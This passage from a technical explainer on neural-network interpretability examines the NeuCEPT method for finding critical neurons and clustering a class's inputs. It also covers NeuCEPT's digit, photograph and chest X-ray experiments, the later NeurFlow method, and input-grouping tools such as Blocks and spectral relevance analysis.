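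Pictures of two, five or ten fish would help to distinguish discrete mechanisms from graded ones. If the mechanisms are discrete, the activations should jump from one pattern to the other as the number of fish rises. In the graded case, leaving out neuron C lowers the logit by 4t, so the explanation "A and B" becomes steadily less accurate as t rises, and the number of mechanisms depends on how much error one accepts.

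## Critical neurons and the NeuCEPT method

NeuCEPT first selects the neurons that carry information about the class logit. Vu and colleagues call these critical neurons. NeuCEPT then clusters the class's inputs by these neurons' activations and treats each cluster as one mechanism.

The program first runs the network on inputs from a single class and records the activations. A class here is the set of inputs that share a predicted label, since the aim is to explain predictions, right or wrong. Restricting the data to one class immediately eliminates any neuron that has the same activation on every member, like neuron A in the three-neuron example.

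### Working back from the logit

In each layer, Vu and colleagues look for a small set of neurons with as much information as possible about the neurons they have already chosen in the next layer:

Sₗ = the set S that maximizes I(Zₗ(S); Zₗ₊₁(Sₗ₊₁)),

where Zₗ(S) is the list of activations of the neurons S in layer l. The set S also has to satisfy a limit on complexity, such as a maximum size. The search starts in the layer just before the output, where the target is the class logit Y, and moves back towards the input.

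This assumes that the layers form a Markov chain, meaning that each layer depends on earlier layers only through the one directly before it. A plain stack of layers satisfies this if Zₗ includes every number the layer passes on. The assumption no longer holds if researchers reduce each feature map to one number, such as its average, because the next layer uses the whole grid. Two pictures can have the same averages but different values at individual positions, and so produce different activations in the next layer. If some connections skip layers, the assumption holds only between points that no connection bypasses.

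The objective measures the information in a set of neurons jointly because neurons can be informative together without being informative alone. *Panning for Gold* (Candès, Fan and colleagues, 2016), the statistics paper behind NeuCEPT's main tool, gives an example equivalent to tossing two fair coins, with an outcome of 1 if exactly one shows heads. Either coin alone gives no information about the outcome, but the two together determine it. Ranking neurons one at a time by their information about the logit would miss such a pair.

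Searching through sets of neurons takes a lot of computation, since a layer of only 100 neurons has about 17 trillion sets of ten. Vu and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-hard, so a fast method for solving every case would also solve many other problems that have no known fast method. Their proof uses the known hard problem of deciding whether some n of the yes/no features in a table determine a target. Finding the n features with the most information about the target would answer this, because features determine the target exactly when their information about it equals the target's entropy.

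### Markov blankets

The Markov blanket of a target T is the smallest set of neurons in a layer that makes the rest of the layer uninformative about T. If M is the blanket and R is the rest of the layer,

I(M and R; T) = I(M; T) + I(R; T | M) = I(M; T),

because the information that R adds once M is known is zero by definition. The blanket therefore has as much information about T as the whole layer, and no other set in the layer can have more. This makes it a solution to the objective, as long as the limit on complexity allows a set of that size.

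This definition also avoids a problem with real-valued activations. The mutual information between a continuous quantity and anything that determines it exactly is infinite, so many sets can tie for the maximum. The blanket is the smallest set to which the other neurons add no information, so defining it doesn't require comparing infinite quantities.

A blanket can exclude neurons that are correlated with the logit but don't affect it. In the earlier table of four invented neurons, B and D both separate single fish from shoals, so both are correlated with the goldfish logit, but only B affects it. Suppose the activations of B and D also vary a little, independently of each other. B's exact value then determines the logit and D adds no information, so the blanket contains only B. However, if D always determined B exactly, observation alone could not show which of them affects the logit.

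### Comparing each layer directly with the logit

Taken literally, the objective requires finding the Markov blanket of Y, then the blanket of those neurons in the previous layer, and so on. Each blanket may contain hundreds of neurons, and their joint distribution is hard to estimate from the pictures of one class. NeuCEPT instead compares every layer directly with Y, which is a single number.

Vu and colleagues justify this with a theorem: the blanket of Y in layer l, written Mₗ(Y), is always contained in Sₗ, the set that the step-by-step search would find. For two layers, 0 and 1, followed by the logit, the proof is:

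1. The neurons S₁ in layer 1 determine Y.
2. The neurons S₀ in layer 0 determine the activations of S₁.
3. S₀ therefore determines Y.
4. If Y has a unique blanket in layer 0, any set that determines Y must contain it, so S₀ contains M₀(Y).

The same argument works for any number of layers. It also gives NeuCEPT its precision guarantee. Suppose a statistical procedure estimates Mₗ(Y), and on average at least 90% of the neurons it returns are in Mₗ(Y). Because Mₗ(Y) is contained in Sₗ, those neurons are also in Sₗ, so the procedure's average precision for Sₗ is at least 90% too.

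The guarantee limits how many wrong neurons the procedure returns, but not how many it misses. Sₗ can also be larger than Mₗ(Y). Suppose two neurons have activations u and v, the next layer computes r = u + v and s = u − v + 10, and the logit is r + s = 2u + 10. If u and v vary independently, the step-by-step search keeps r and s, and then both earlier neurons. The direct comparison keeps only the neuron with activation u, because v cancels out of the logit.

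If v is 0 for a single fish and 4 for a shoal, the direct comparison drops the neuron that divides the class. This is reasonable if only the goldfish logit matters, since changing v doesn't affect it. But selecting neurons by the objective that the theorem is meant to serve would have kept this one.

### Model-X knockoffs

NeuCEPT estimates the blanket with model-X knockoffs, a method that Candès and colleagues developed for problems such as finding which of many genetic variants affect a disease. For each neuron, the method adds a synthetic copy that has no effect on the logit. It then selects the neurons that seem clearly more important than their copies.

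The program makes a copy of each neuron, and the copies must meet two requirements. Swapping any set of neurons with their copies must leave the joint distribution of all the originals and copies unchanged, and the program must make the copies without using the logit. Shuffling a neuron's values among the pictures would not work, because it would destroy the neuron's correlations with other neurons. An irrelevant neuron correlated with an important one would then seem more useful than its copy.

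If the activations follow a joint normal distribution, a formula gives suitable copies. Each copy has the same mean and variance as its original and the same correlations with the other neurons. Only its correlation with its own original can be chosen, and a lower correlation makes the two easier to distinguish. Strong correlations between neurons limit how low it can be. If two neurons have a correlation of 0.8 and each is given the same correlation with its own copy, that value can't be lower than 0.6. If the two neurons have a correlation of 0.99, the minimum is 0.98. Candès and colleagues warn that copies this close to the originals leave the method with little power to detect relevant variables.

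**Compare importance.** The program fits one model that predicts the logit from the neurons and copies together. A common choice is the lasso, a form of linear regression that penalizes large weights and sets many of them to zero. If bⱼ is the fitted weight of neuron j and b̃ⱼ that of its copy, the difference statistic is

Wⱼ = |bⱼ| − |b̃ⱼ|.

A large positive Wⱼ is evidence that the neuron belongs to the blanket. A neuron is null if it adds no information about the logit once all the other neurons are known. A null neuron and its copy are interchangeable, so its Wⱼ is equally likely to be positive or negative. Candès and colleagues prove that the signs for null neurons behave like independent coin flips. This holds for any importance measure that treats originals and copies alike, so the model doesn't have to be linear.

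**Choose a threshold.** The false discovery rate is the expected share of the selected neurons that are null. It equals 1 minus the precision, so a precision of 75% corresponds to a rate q of 0.25. The program selects every neuron with Wⱼ ≥ τ, where

τ = min { t > 0 : (1 + #{j : Wⱼ ≤ −t}) / #{j : Wⱼ ≥ t} ≤ q }

and # means "the number of". The denominator is the number of neurons the program would select at threshold t. It can't observe how many of these are null, but null neurons are as likely to fall at or below −t as at or above t. The number at or below −t therefore provides an estimate, and adding 1 makes it slightly conservative.

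For example, suppose ten neurons have W values of 10, 9, 8, 7, 6, 5, 3, 1, −2 and −4. The 10 might come from a neuron with a fitted weight of 11 whose copy has a weight of 1. With q = 0.25, the program tries the thresholds in order:

| t | Neurons with W ≥ t | Neurons with W ≤ −t | Estimated false share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 2 | 3/8 = 0.38 |
| 2 | 7 | 2 | 3/7 = 0.43 |
| 3 | 7 | 1 | 2/7 = 0.29 |
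| 4 | 6 | 1 | 2/6 = 0.33 |
| 5 | 6 | 0 | 1/6 = 0.17 |

The smallest threshold that meets the target is 5, so the program selects six neurons.

Vu and colleagues print the numerator with Wⱼ ≤ t instead of Wⱼ ≤ −t, which would count weakly positive neurons as evidence of false discoveries. In the example, the ratio would never fall below 0.5, and the program would select nothing. The printed inequality is presumably a misprint, since NeuCEPT does select neurons in their experiments.

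Because of the added 1, the program must select at least 1/q neurons or none at all. A precision of 75% requires at least four neurons, and 90% requires at least ten. If a logit depends on only three neurons in a layer, a program set to 90% will usually return an empty list, and any other list it returns will include at least seven wrong neurons. Candès and colleagues also give a version without the added 1. It would select eight neurons in the example, but it only controls a slightly weaker form of the false discovery rate.

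The guarantee holds for any relation between the neurons and the logit, but it requires knowing the joint distribution of the activations, which in practice the program has to estimate from the pictures. Vu and colleagues rely on tests by Candès and colleagues, in which a rough estimate of the covariances rarely raised the false discovery rate above its target but reduced power by about 20%.

Activations may be a harder case. Many are exactly zero, and the activations of a neuron that divides a class can have a distribution with two peaks. If the program draws its copies from a normal distribution with the right means and covariances, the copies will have neither feature. The neuron and its copy are then not interchangeable, so the guarantee is only approximate for the kind of neuron the method is meant to find.

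Candès and colleagues describe another test, which redraws the values of one variable at a time and measures how often the redrawn version seems as important as the original. In their simulations, it detected more of the relevant variables than knockoffs did, but it repeats the analysis many times for each variable, while knockoffs need only one analysis for all of them.

### From critical neurons to clusters

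The second part of NeuCEPT sorts the inputs into K clusters using the activations of the critical neurons in all the chosen layers. The user sets K and can also limit the number of neurons per layer. If there is a limit, the program first merges similar neurons until each layer meets it.

The merging step is based on how Candès and colleagues handle strongly correlated variables. They group such variables, keep one representative of each group and run knockoffs on the representatives, so that the test doesn't have to distinguish between near duplicates. In NeuCEPT's published algorithms, merging comes after the knockoffs, so it can simplify the clustering but can't recover neurons that the test missed because they were too strongly correlated.

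The result also depends on how the program merges neurons. In the three-neuron example, B and C have a correlation of −1. Their average is 2 on every picture, so averaging them would erase the division, while keeping either one as a representative would preserve it.

The algorithms return clusters but don't identify which neurons divide the class. Finding those neurons requires comparing each critical neuron's histograms on different clusters, as Vu and colleagues did for neuron 322. The algorithms don't specify how different the histograms must be. One could rank the neurons by Carbonnelle and De Vleeschouwer's score s, treating a cluster as the subset and computing s on pictures not used in the clustering.

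### The method applied to the three-neuron example

Vu and colleagues don't discuss cases like the three-neuron example, but the definitions are enough to work out what their method would find. The table shows the original network and three variants. One variant adds a neuron G, with a weight of 1, that is 0 on dark pictures and 8 on bright ones. Half the pictures of each kind are bright.

| Network | Goldfish logit | Markov blanket of the logit |
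|---|---|---|
| Original | 9 on every picture | Empty |
| C's weight cut to 0.5 | 9 for single fish, 7 for shoals | {B} or {C} |
| Brightness neuron G added | 9 for dark pictures, 17 for bright ones | {G} |
| B and C vary slightly and independently | Close to 9 | {B, C} |

In the original network, the method selects nothing because the logit is constant.

When C's weight is 0.5, the logit differs between the two kinds of picture. Either B or C alone determines it, so there are two smallest sets. The theorem assumes a unique blanket, so its conclusion can fail here. The step-by-step search might choose {B} while the direct comparison chooses {C}, which is not contained in {B}.

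Candès and colleagues discuss a similar case with three variables, where any two determine the third. To avoid the ambiguity, they define relevance for one variable at a time, using the definition of "null" given above. By that definition, B is null because C determines the logit, and C is null because B does. The correct selection is therefore empty, and the knockoff procedure also selects nothing. Since B always equals 4 − C, the swapping requirement forces B's copy to be identical to B, so the difference statistic is 0 for B, and likewise for C. The method therefore misses the division even though the logit now reflects it.

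Adding the brightness neuron to the original network causes a different failure. The blanket is unique and the procedure could identify it with perfect precision, but the blanket contains only G. The clusters would therefore separate dark pictures from bright ones and contain no information about the number of fish. This failure is harder to notice than an empty list because the method returns a neuron with two clearly separate humps.

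Exact relations like these are unusual in a real network. If B and C each vary a little independently, the logit is 5 + B + C, and computing it exactly requires both values. The blanket is then {B, C}, and clustering can find the division. Candès and colleagues likewise note that a little noise restores a unique set of relevant variables in their own example. But B and C belong to the blanket only because they determine small fluctuations in the logit that are unrelated to the number of fish.

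If G is also present, the blanket is {B, C, G}, and the result depends on the number of clusters, K. Single fish and shoals are about 5.7 apart in the activations of B and C, while dark and bright pictures are 8 apart in the activation of G. K-means with two clusters would therefore split the class by brightness. With four clusters, it could find dark single fish, bright single fish, dark shoals and bright shoals.

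### What the precision guarantee covers

Neuron A also belongs to the blanket if it varies only slightly. If A ranges from 4.99 to 5.01, independently of the other neurons, computing the logit exactly requires its value. The definition doesn't depend on how much a neuron contributes to the logit's variation.

In the layer just before the logits, this applies to almost every neuron. Candès and colleagues prove that, in models where the outcome depends on a weighted sum, a variable is relevant exactly when its weight isn't zero, as long as no variable can be predicted perfectly from the others. The class logit is a weighted sum of this layer's activations. ResNet-50 has 2,048 neurons there, and ordinary training rarely leaves a weight at exactly zero. Nearly every neuron that varies independently over the class therefore belongs to the blanket, so 20 neurons chosen at random would probably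 have a precision close to 100%.

A small sample makes it hard to check whether the neurons vary independently. Across 50 pictures, the values of any one of the 2,048 neurons will usually equal some weighted sum of the values of 50 others. The pictures alone can't show which of these relations also hold on new pictures, so the program needs further assumptions about the distribution.

Since almost every neuron in this layer is relevant, the selection depends mostly on how strong the evidence is for each one. Candès and colleagues scale the variables to a standard deviation of 1 when constructing the copies. If the regression uses activations scaled this way, the true weight of neuron i becomes wᵢσᵢ, where wᵢ is its weight into the logit and σᵢ is its standard deviation over the class. The absolute value of wᵢσᵢ is the standard deviation of the neuron's contribution to the logit. The procedure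 should therefore tend to favour neurons whose contributions vary most, although the lasso's penalty and correlations between neurons can change the order.

That standard deviation is easy to compute directly, and it picks out B and C even in the original three-neuron example. Knockoffs therefore seem to add little in the last layer. The case for using them is stronger in earlier layers, where a neuron has no single weight into the logit.

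An inequality shows what the blanket does guarantee about a division D of the class, such as one fish or many. Because the blanket M determines the logit Y,

I(M; D) ≥ I(Y; D).

The blanket has at least as much information about the division as the logit does. If C's weight is 0.5 and both neurons have a little independent noise, the logit still almost always identifies the kind of picture, so the blanket must too. In the brightness example, the logit has no information about the number of fish, so the blanket need not have any either. This minimum applies to the true blanket, but the estimated set can have less information because the precision guarantee allows it to miss relevant neurons.

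NeuCEPT is therefore better suited to subsets with different logits than to subsets for which the network computes the same logit in different ways. Chest X-rays with and without a drain would be good candidates if drains raise the pneumothorax logit. Researchers who already suspect a division can compare the logits of the two subsets before running the method. If the logits are nearly the same, an empty or irrelevant result from NeuCEPT is weak evidence about whether the network processes the subsets differently.

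### NeurFlow, a later method

My Thai, one of the developers of NeuCEPT, later worked on *NeurFlow* (Cao, Hoang and colleagues, 2025), which also works backwards from the class logit but uses attribution instead of mutual information. *NeurFlow* collects the images that a network assigns to a class and cuts them into patches of several sizes. For each neuron, beginning with the class logit, it lists the patches that activate the neuron most. It then searches for a small set of neurons in the layer below whose removal would change this list as much as possible.

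Trying every set would take too long, so they score each lower neuron by integrated gradients, add up its scores over the listed patches and keep the neurons with the largest totals, ignoring the sign. They report that these scores correlate strongly with how much removing the neuron changes the list. They then repeat the procedure for each selected neuron.

The selection therefore relies on totals, which Vu and colleagues criticize. In the three-neuron example, it would choose only A if it could keep a single neuron. But NeurFlow next sorts each neuron's patches into groups by the average activations in the layer below, using a measure of how well separated the groups are to choose their number. It then calculates the lower neurons' contributions to each group separately. For neuron i and group g, the weight is

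wᵢ(g) = Tᵢ(g) / Σⱼ |Tⱼ(g)|,

where Tᵢ(g) is the neuron's total attribution over the group and the sum runs over the selected neurons.

Suppose NeurFlow keeps all three neurons and its patches are whole pictures of both kinds. The weights would then be:

| Group | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single fish | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0 |
| Shoals | 0.56 | 0 | 0.44 |

The division is visible in a network where NeuCEPT would select no neurons. But NeurFlow can miss a subset because it examines only the patches that activate a neuron most. If shoals gave a slightly lower logit than single fish, they might not appear among those patches.

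Cao and colleagues include NeuCEPT among earlier methods for finding neurons that are important to the output, and they criticise all of these methods for analysing one neuron at a time. This criticism doesn't fit NeuCEPT well, because its objective concerns sets of neurons and its clustering uses many activations together. The criticism fits NeuCEPT's last step better, where a person compares the histograms of individual neurons.

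NeurFlow also goes further than NeuCEPT in testing whether a network uses what the method finds. NeuCEPT's two algorithms only observe activations, whereas Cao and colleagues masked neurons associated with biases that other researchers had suspected in ImageNet classifiers, to confirm that the predictions depended on those neurons.

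## Experiments with NeuCEPT on digits, photographs and chest X-rays

Nobody knows in advance which mechanisms an ordinary image classifier uses, so NeuCEPT's clusters can't be checked against known mechanisms. Vu and colleagues therefore first tested the method on networks they had trained to contain known divisions. They then tried it on Inception-v3 and on CheXNet, which detects pneumonia in chest X-rays.

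### Planting ten digits under two labels

The planted network first learns to classify the ten handwritten digits. Starting from those weights, it then learns the simpler task of labeling each digit "even" or "odd". Vu and colleagues call this two-stage process prior-knowledge training. They expect the network to keep recognizing the separate digits and to merge them only at the end. If so, it has five mechanisms for "even" pictures, one each for 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8, and another five for "odd" pictures.

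A control network learns "even or odd" from the start and never receives the digit labels. A good method should recover five groups per label in the planted network but not in the control. A method that finds the digits equally well in both may only be detecting differences already present in the pixels.

The two networks for digits are LeNets, a small, early type of convolutional network. They are the pair on which a probe for "even or odd" gave similar results but a probe for the ten digits gave different ones. Researchers would train a ten-digit probe only if they already suspected that the digits matter. NeuCEPT forms its clusters without the digit labels, which the researchers need only to score the result.

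### Scoring the clusters

The score is the entropy of the original labels inside the clusters. Let n be the number of pictures, nₖ the number in cluster k, and pₖ(c) the share of cluster k whose original label is c. Then

E = −Σₖ (nₖ/n) Σ_c pₖ(c) log₂ pₖ(c).

This is the average uncertainty that remains about a picture's digit once its cluster is known. Lower is better, and 0 means that every cluster contains pictures of only one digit.

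For example, take 500 pictures with the label "even", 100 of each digit, in five clusters of 100.

| Contents of the clusters | Entropy of each cluster (bits) | Score |
|---|---|---|
| One digit in each | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| 0, 2 and 6 in clusters of their own, 4 and 8 mixed evenly in the other two | 0, 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0.40 |
| 90 of one digit and 10 of another in each | 0.47 in all five | 0.47 |
| 20 of every digit in each | 2.32 in all five | 2.32 |

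A better score doesn't always mean higher accuracy. The second row has a better score than the third, but guessing the most common digit in each cluster would be right 80% of the time in the second row and 90% in the third. The score also tends to fall as the number of clusters K rises, reaching 0 if every picture has its own cluster, so comparisons are fair only at the same K.

A method should score low in the planted network and higher in the control. Suppose one method scores 0.4 in the planted network and 1.6 in the control, while another scores 0.3 and 0.4. The second method finds purer groups in both networks, but its groups are almost as pure in the control, where nobody planted them. The first method is more sensitive to the difference between the networks, which is what Vu and colleagues want from their non-redundancy requirement.

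### Results for the digits and for CIFAR-10

With K = 5, the number of planted digits per label, the clusters built on NeuCEPT's neurons matched the digits better than clusters built on neurons chosen by attribution methods. Vu and colleagues plot the entropies without listing the values, so it is hard to say how large the advantage was.

They repeated the experiment with a VGG network, a deeper type of convolutional network, and the colour pictures of CIFAR-10. The network first learned all ten classes and then learned only to label pictures "animal" or "object". The result was weaker than for the digits. CIFAR-10 has six kinds of animal and four kinds of vehicle, so no single number of clusters (K) fits both labels. With five clusters, two kinds of animal have to share one, and the best possible score for animals is 0.33 bits if the classes are equally large.

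The VGG experiment also has a more serious weakness. The researchers froze the weights of the early layers during the second stage of training, so those layers still compute exactly what they did when the network sorted images into ten classes, and they retain any information about those classes. This makes the planted division easy to find, but finding it doesn't show that the later layers use it to decide between "animal" and "object". Similarly, the language networks of Ravichander and colleagues retained information about tense that their task didn't require.

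The cluster score can't detect this problem, since it measures how much information the activations contain about the original classes. Antverg and Belinkov (2021) raise the same objection to rankings of neurons in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, showing that the information neurons encode differs from the information a model uses.

Vu and colleagues added noise to neurons to test how much the predictions depend on them. This ablation test can confirm that a neuron affects the label, but they would have to swap activations between a 4 and an 8 to show that the even/odd network uses the difference between the two digits.

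The control LeNet, trained only on "even or odd", may still have learned something about individual digits, although the experiment assumes that it has no separate mechanisms for them. A network can develop divisions that aren't in its training labels, as Yang and colleagues found with merged CIFAR-10 classes. The ten-digit probe suggests that the control learned less about individual digits than the planted network did, so the comparison is still useful, but the difference between the two networks is one of degree.

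### The baselines and the precision setting

The attribution methods in these comparisons ranked neurons by their total attribution over the class, and none of the baselines ranked them by how much their attribution varied within it. In the three-neuron example, ranking by total puts A first, which K-means cannot use to divide the class. Ranking by standard deviation puts B or C first, and K-means would produce two perfect clusters with either one.

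So the digit experiment supports the objection to class totals. It is much weaker evidence for knockoffs, mutual information or the rest of NeuCEPT, because a far simpler change to the baselines might have worked as well. A fair baseline would select the same number of neurons per layer by the standard deviation of their contributions and pass them to the same clustering step.

Vu and colleagues also set the guaranteed precision fairly low, at 0.6 for Inception-v3 and CheXNet and as low as 0.4 for CIFAR-10. At 0.4, up to 60% of the selected neurons may be irrelevant to the logit on average, even if all the assumptions behind the guarantee hold. If 40% of the neurons in a layer are relevant, choosing at random achieves the same precision on average. A low setting is useful because a strict one can select almost no neurons when they are strongly correlated. But the clustering step then uses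 the selected neurons, and an irrelevant one that varies a lot can pull the clusters towards a division unrelated to the label.

### Goldfish and bees in Inception-v3

With four clusters per class, Vu and colleagues found that neuron 322 separates single goldfish from shoals, and that neuron 305 separates close views of a single bee from pictures dominated by flowers. Neither neuron is among the most active for its class.

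These cases illustrate the idea of a divided class well, but they are weak evidence. The precision setting of 0.6 applies to the list as a whole and doesn't guarantee that any particular neuron on it is relevant to the logit. In a list of ten, four could be irrelevant, and neuron 322 could be one of them.

The search also left a lot of room to pick the most striking histograms. Four clusters can be paired in six ways, so a list of 100 neurons would give 600 pairs of histograms. Since the clusters come from the activations of the listed neurons, many of those pairs would differ anyway. A stronger test would be to choose the neuron in advance, have someone count the fish in new pictures without seeing the activations, and then compare the counts with that neuron's activations.

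Even if the difference also appears in new pictures, the description of it may be wrong. A photograph of one goldfish usually shows a large fish up close, while a photograph of a shoal shows many small ones. Neuron 322 could respond to the size of the fish rather than their number, and its histograms would look the same. Pictures of one small, distant fish would help tell the two explanations apart.

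The bee neuron raises a more practically important question, which is whether the network takes flowers as evidence of bees. Neuhaus and colleagues tested for such a shortcut with photographs of feeders without hummingbirds, and the equivalent here would be photographs of flowers without bees. If the network labels many of them "bee", and does so less often when neuron 305 is set to the value it takes on single bees, the neuron is part of a shortcut. Vu and colleagues report no intervention on either neuron.

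Hayne's *Much Easier Said than Done* (2022) gives a reason to doubt that such neurons matter much. Hayne removed groups of units from four image networks, including a VGG network and a ResNet. The neurons that probes picked out were only weakly related to the neurons whose removal did damage. A combination of a unit's selectivity and its average activity predicted the damage better. A neuron that separates two kinds of picture but is not very active may therefore matter less than its histogram suggests. But because Hayne removed units in groups, the result doesn't show how much neuron 322 or 305 matters individually.

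### Unreliable pneumonia predictions in CheXNet

The X-ray experiment measures a more useful outcome, whether CheXNet's pneumonia predictions are correct. The share that are correct is called precision, which is unrelated to the precision of the neuron selection. Vu and colleagues found that it differed greatly between clusters.

| Set of pneumonia predictions | Number | Precision |
|---|---|---|
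| All | 2,978 | 60.6% |
| Reliable subset | 180 | 91.3% |
| Unreliable subset | 150 | 36.7% |

They then looked at CheXNet's heat maps, which mark the parts of the X-ray that contributed most to each prediction. In the unreliable subset, the false alarms generally relied on areas outside the lungs. Pneumonia is an infection of the lungs, so a prediction based on other areas is suspect.

This is stronger evidence than the goldfish histograms because the clustering didn't use the true labels. Nothing in the procedure forces the clusters to differ in precision. Chance is also an unlikely explanation. If someone drew 150 of these predictions at random, the precision would usually be within 8 percentage points of 60.6%, and even the worst of 20 such draws would typically be about 53%. (The calculation treats the X-rays as independent. Several images of one patient would tend to land in the same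 cluster and be right or wrong together, which makes extreme values more likely.)

Vu and colleagues report no check on held-out data, so it is unclear whether the subsets would hold up on new patients. A simple check would be to keep the selected neurons and the cluster centres fixed, assign each new X-ray to the nearest centre, and see whether the predictions in the unreliable cluster are still mostly wrong. The 36.7% is probably somewhat too low and the 91.3% somewhat too high, because the researchers singled out these subsets for their extreme values.

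Another possible explanation is that the clusters partly sort the X-rays by how high the pneumonia logit is, since NeuCEPT selects neurons for their information about that logit. Predictions with a low logit are often less reliable, and they can be found without analyzing neurons. Comparing the clusters with the 150 pneumonia predictions that have the lowest logits would test this explanation. If their precision is also near 37%, the clusters have added little. If it is closer to 50%, NeuCEPT has found a fault that can't be seen from the logit alone.

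The heat maps suggest a real fault, but they also need to be compared with those from the reliable subset. If those fall outside the lungs too, the heat maps can't explain the difference between the subsets. A heat map shows which parts of an image supported the network's prediction, but not whether the critical neurons respond to anything there. Label errors could also contribute, since some correct predictions will count as false alarms in a cluster where the collection's labels are often wrong.

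On these figures, the subset would be of little use as a filter. Discarding its 150 predictions would raise precision only from 60.6% to about 61.9%, and about 55 of the discarded predictions would be correct. More than nine in ten of CheXNet's false alarms lie outside the subset. A hospital could instead send the subset to a radiologist for review, which would keep the correct predictions, but relying on the subset would be justified only after a held-out test.

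### Later tests of the neurons

All these results date from 2022, and no independent group appears to have repeated them. The closest thing to a re-test is Cao and colleagues' 2025 comparison of NeuCEPT with NeurFlow. My Thai worked on both methods, so this isn't an independent check, and the researchers had a new method to promote.

In one test, researchers had NeuCEPT and NeurFlow each select 16 neurons in a late layer of ResNet-50 for three classes: bald eagle, great white shark and bee. They sorted the neurons into groups with NeurFlow's procedure, picked the two groups that best matched a misclassified image, and masked the neurons in each group. For the bald eagle and the shark, masking NeuCEPT's groups had no effect on the predicted probabilities, while masking NeurFlow's groups, which had fewer neurons, changed them substantially. For the bee, masking either method's groups changed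 the prediction.

Failing in two of three classes is a poor result for neurons called critical. But the test is small, and it favours NeurFlow because it uses NeurFlow's grouping. It also masks only part of each selection, so other neurons may have compensated. A neuron can also carry information about a logit without having much effect on it.

Cao and colleagues also used knockoff scores to rank neurons by importance, which they measured by how much removing a neuron changed the image patches that most activate a target neuron. In the last ten layers of ResNet-50 and GoogLeNet, an older image classifier, the knockoff scores predicted this change less well than integrated gradients and other attribution methods. This is a fair criticism of using the scores as a ranking, but knockoffs are meant for selecting variables, and the strength of the evidence for a neuron needn't match the size of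 its effect.

A third comparison is more favorable to NeuCEPT. For ten random classes, the researchers selected equal numbers of neurons with NeuCEPT, NeurFlow and NeuronMCT, another method for finding neurons that matter to a network's output. They measured the overlap between the selections with the F1 score, which for lists of equal length is the share of neurons in common.

| Network | NeuCEPT and NeurFlow | NeuCEPT and NeuronMCT | NeurFlow and NeuronMCT |
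|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.72 |
| GoogLeNet | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.79 |

About half of NeuCEPT's neurons also appear on each of the other methods' lists, which overlap more with each other than with NeuCEPT's. Two random lists of 16 neurons from a layer of 2,048 would share less than 1% of their neurons on average, so NeuCEPT's selection is far from arbitrary.

The lower agreement could mean that NeuCEPT picks up more irrelevant neurons, which would be unsurprising given its precision of 0.6 or less, or that it finds informative neurons that the other methods miss. These tests can't distinguish between the two explanations because they measure importance, and a neuron like A would do well on all of them without dividing its class. Repeating the planted-digit experiment with a baseline that ranks neurons by within-class variation would be more informative.

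## Grouping the inputs first and finding the neurons afterwards

NeuCEPT selects neurons that carry information about the logit before it clusters the pictures, so it can miss a division that leaves the logit unchanged. One way to avoid this is to divide the class into groups first, then rank the neurons by how much their activations differ between the groups. In the three-neuron example, where NeuCEPT would select nothing, K-means on all three activations puts the pictures of single fish in one group and the pictures of shoals in the other. The absolute value of the score s is then 0 for neuron A and infinite for B and C, so the two neurons that divide the class rank first.

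Researchers have grouped inputs using activations, heat maps, neurons' contributions and the network's errors. Many stop after forming the groups, because looking at the pictures in each group is often enough to reveal a fault. Several of these methods don't rank neurons, so the user would have to add that step.

### Correlated activations and types of mushroom

Alsallakh, Jourabloo and colleagues (2017), in *Do Convolutional Neural Networks Learn Class Hierarchy?*, describe Blocks, a visual tool for inspecting image classifiers. Its main display shows class averages, but a separate window shows a single class picture by picture:

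1. The program records the activations in a chosen layer for every picture in the class.
2. It computes the correlation between the activations for each pair of pictures and puts the results in a square table.
3. It reorders the table so that similar pictures are next to each other, using spectral clustering (explained below).
4. The user looks for blocks of high correlation along the diagonal and selects one.
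5. The program reorders the neurons by their responses to the pictures in that block.

In the three-neuron example, two pictures of the same kind have a correlation of 1, while a picture of a single fish and one of a shoal have a correlation of −0.14, so the table would show two clear blocks. For the class "mushroom" in GoogLeNet, the table shows several blocks, including one of red mushrooms. Repeating the steps for successive layers shows where in the network these types separate.

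The fifth step has the same weakness as ranking by class totals, since a neuron that responds strongly to every mushroom can come first. Alsallakh and colleagues have a better formula, which they use to find neurons for groups of classes such as wheeled vehicles:

R = (lower quartile of the neuron's responses in the group) / (upper quartile of its responses outside the group).

A high R means that most pictures in the group activate the neuron more than most other pictures do. If we calculate R for single fish within the goldfish class, neuron A has an R of 5/5 = 1, and a neuron with a value of 4 on single fish and 1 on shoals has an R of 4.

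The same tool revealed a division within the strawberry class. One of the four most relevant neurons for that class in a middle layer responds to red objects. Unripe or greyscale strawberries don't activate it, and the network often misclassifies them. Alsallakh and colleagues attribute the errors to the missing activation. That is plausible, but removing the colour from a picture affects many neurons, so they would need to restore this neuron's usual value to show that it is responsible.

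### Heat maps and the tag on the horse photographs

Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, group pictures by their heat maps. They compute the maps with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which starts from the class score and distributes it backwards to the pixels, one layer at a time. If neuron i contributes z_ij to the activation of neuron j in the next layer, its relevance is

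Rᵢ = Σⱼ (z_ij / Σₖ z_kj) Rⱼ,

where k runs over all the neurons that feed j. A neuron that provides 3 of the 4 units of input to j therefore gets three quarters of j's relevance. The relevances of all the pixels add up to the class score.

Their method, spectral relevance analysis, shrinks each heat map to 20 × 20 values and links it to the heat maps most similar to it. Let W be a table with a 1 for each linked pair and 0 elsewhere, and let D be a diagonal matrix that holds each picture's number of links. The method computes the eigenvalues of

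L = D − W.

The number of zero eigenvalues equals the number of groups with no links between them. For example, take six pictures in two groups of three, with links between all the pictures in a group. The eigenvalues are 0, 0, 3, 3, 3 and 3, and the two zeros reveal the two groups. Adding one link between the groups changes the eigenvalues to 0, 0.44, 3, 3, 3 and 4.56. The second one is no longer zero, but the large jump after it, called the eigengap, still points to two groups. K-means on the eigenvectors then assigns each picture to a group. (Lapuschkin and colleagues use a normalised version of L, which allows comparisons between classes of different sizes.)

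They tried this on PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 photographs with 20 kinds of object. One of their models was a Fisher vector classifier, an older type of image classifier that is not a neural network. Its heat maps for "horse" fell into four groups:

- horses with riders
- a source tag in upright photographs
- hurdles and other surroundings of show jumping
- a source tag in wide photographs.

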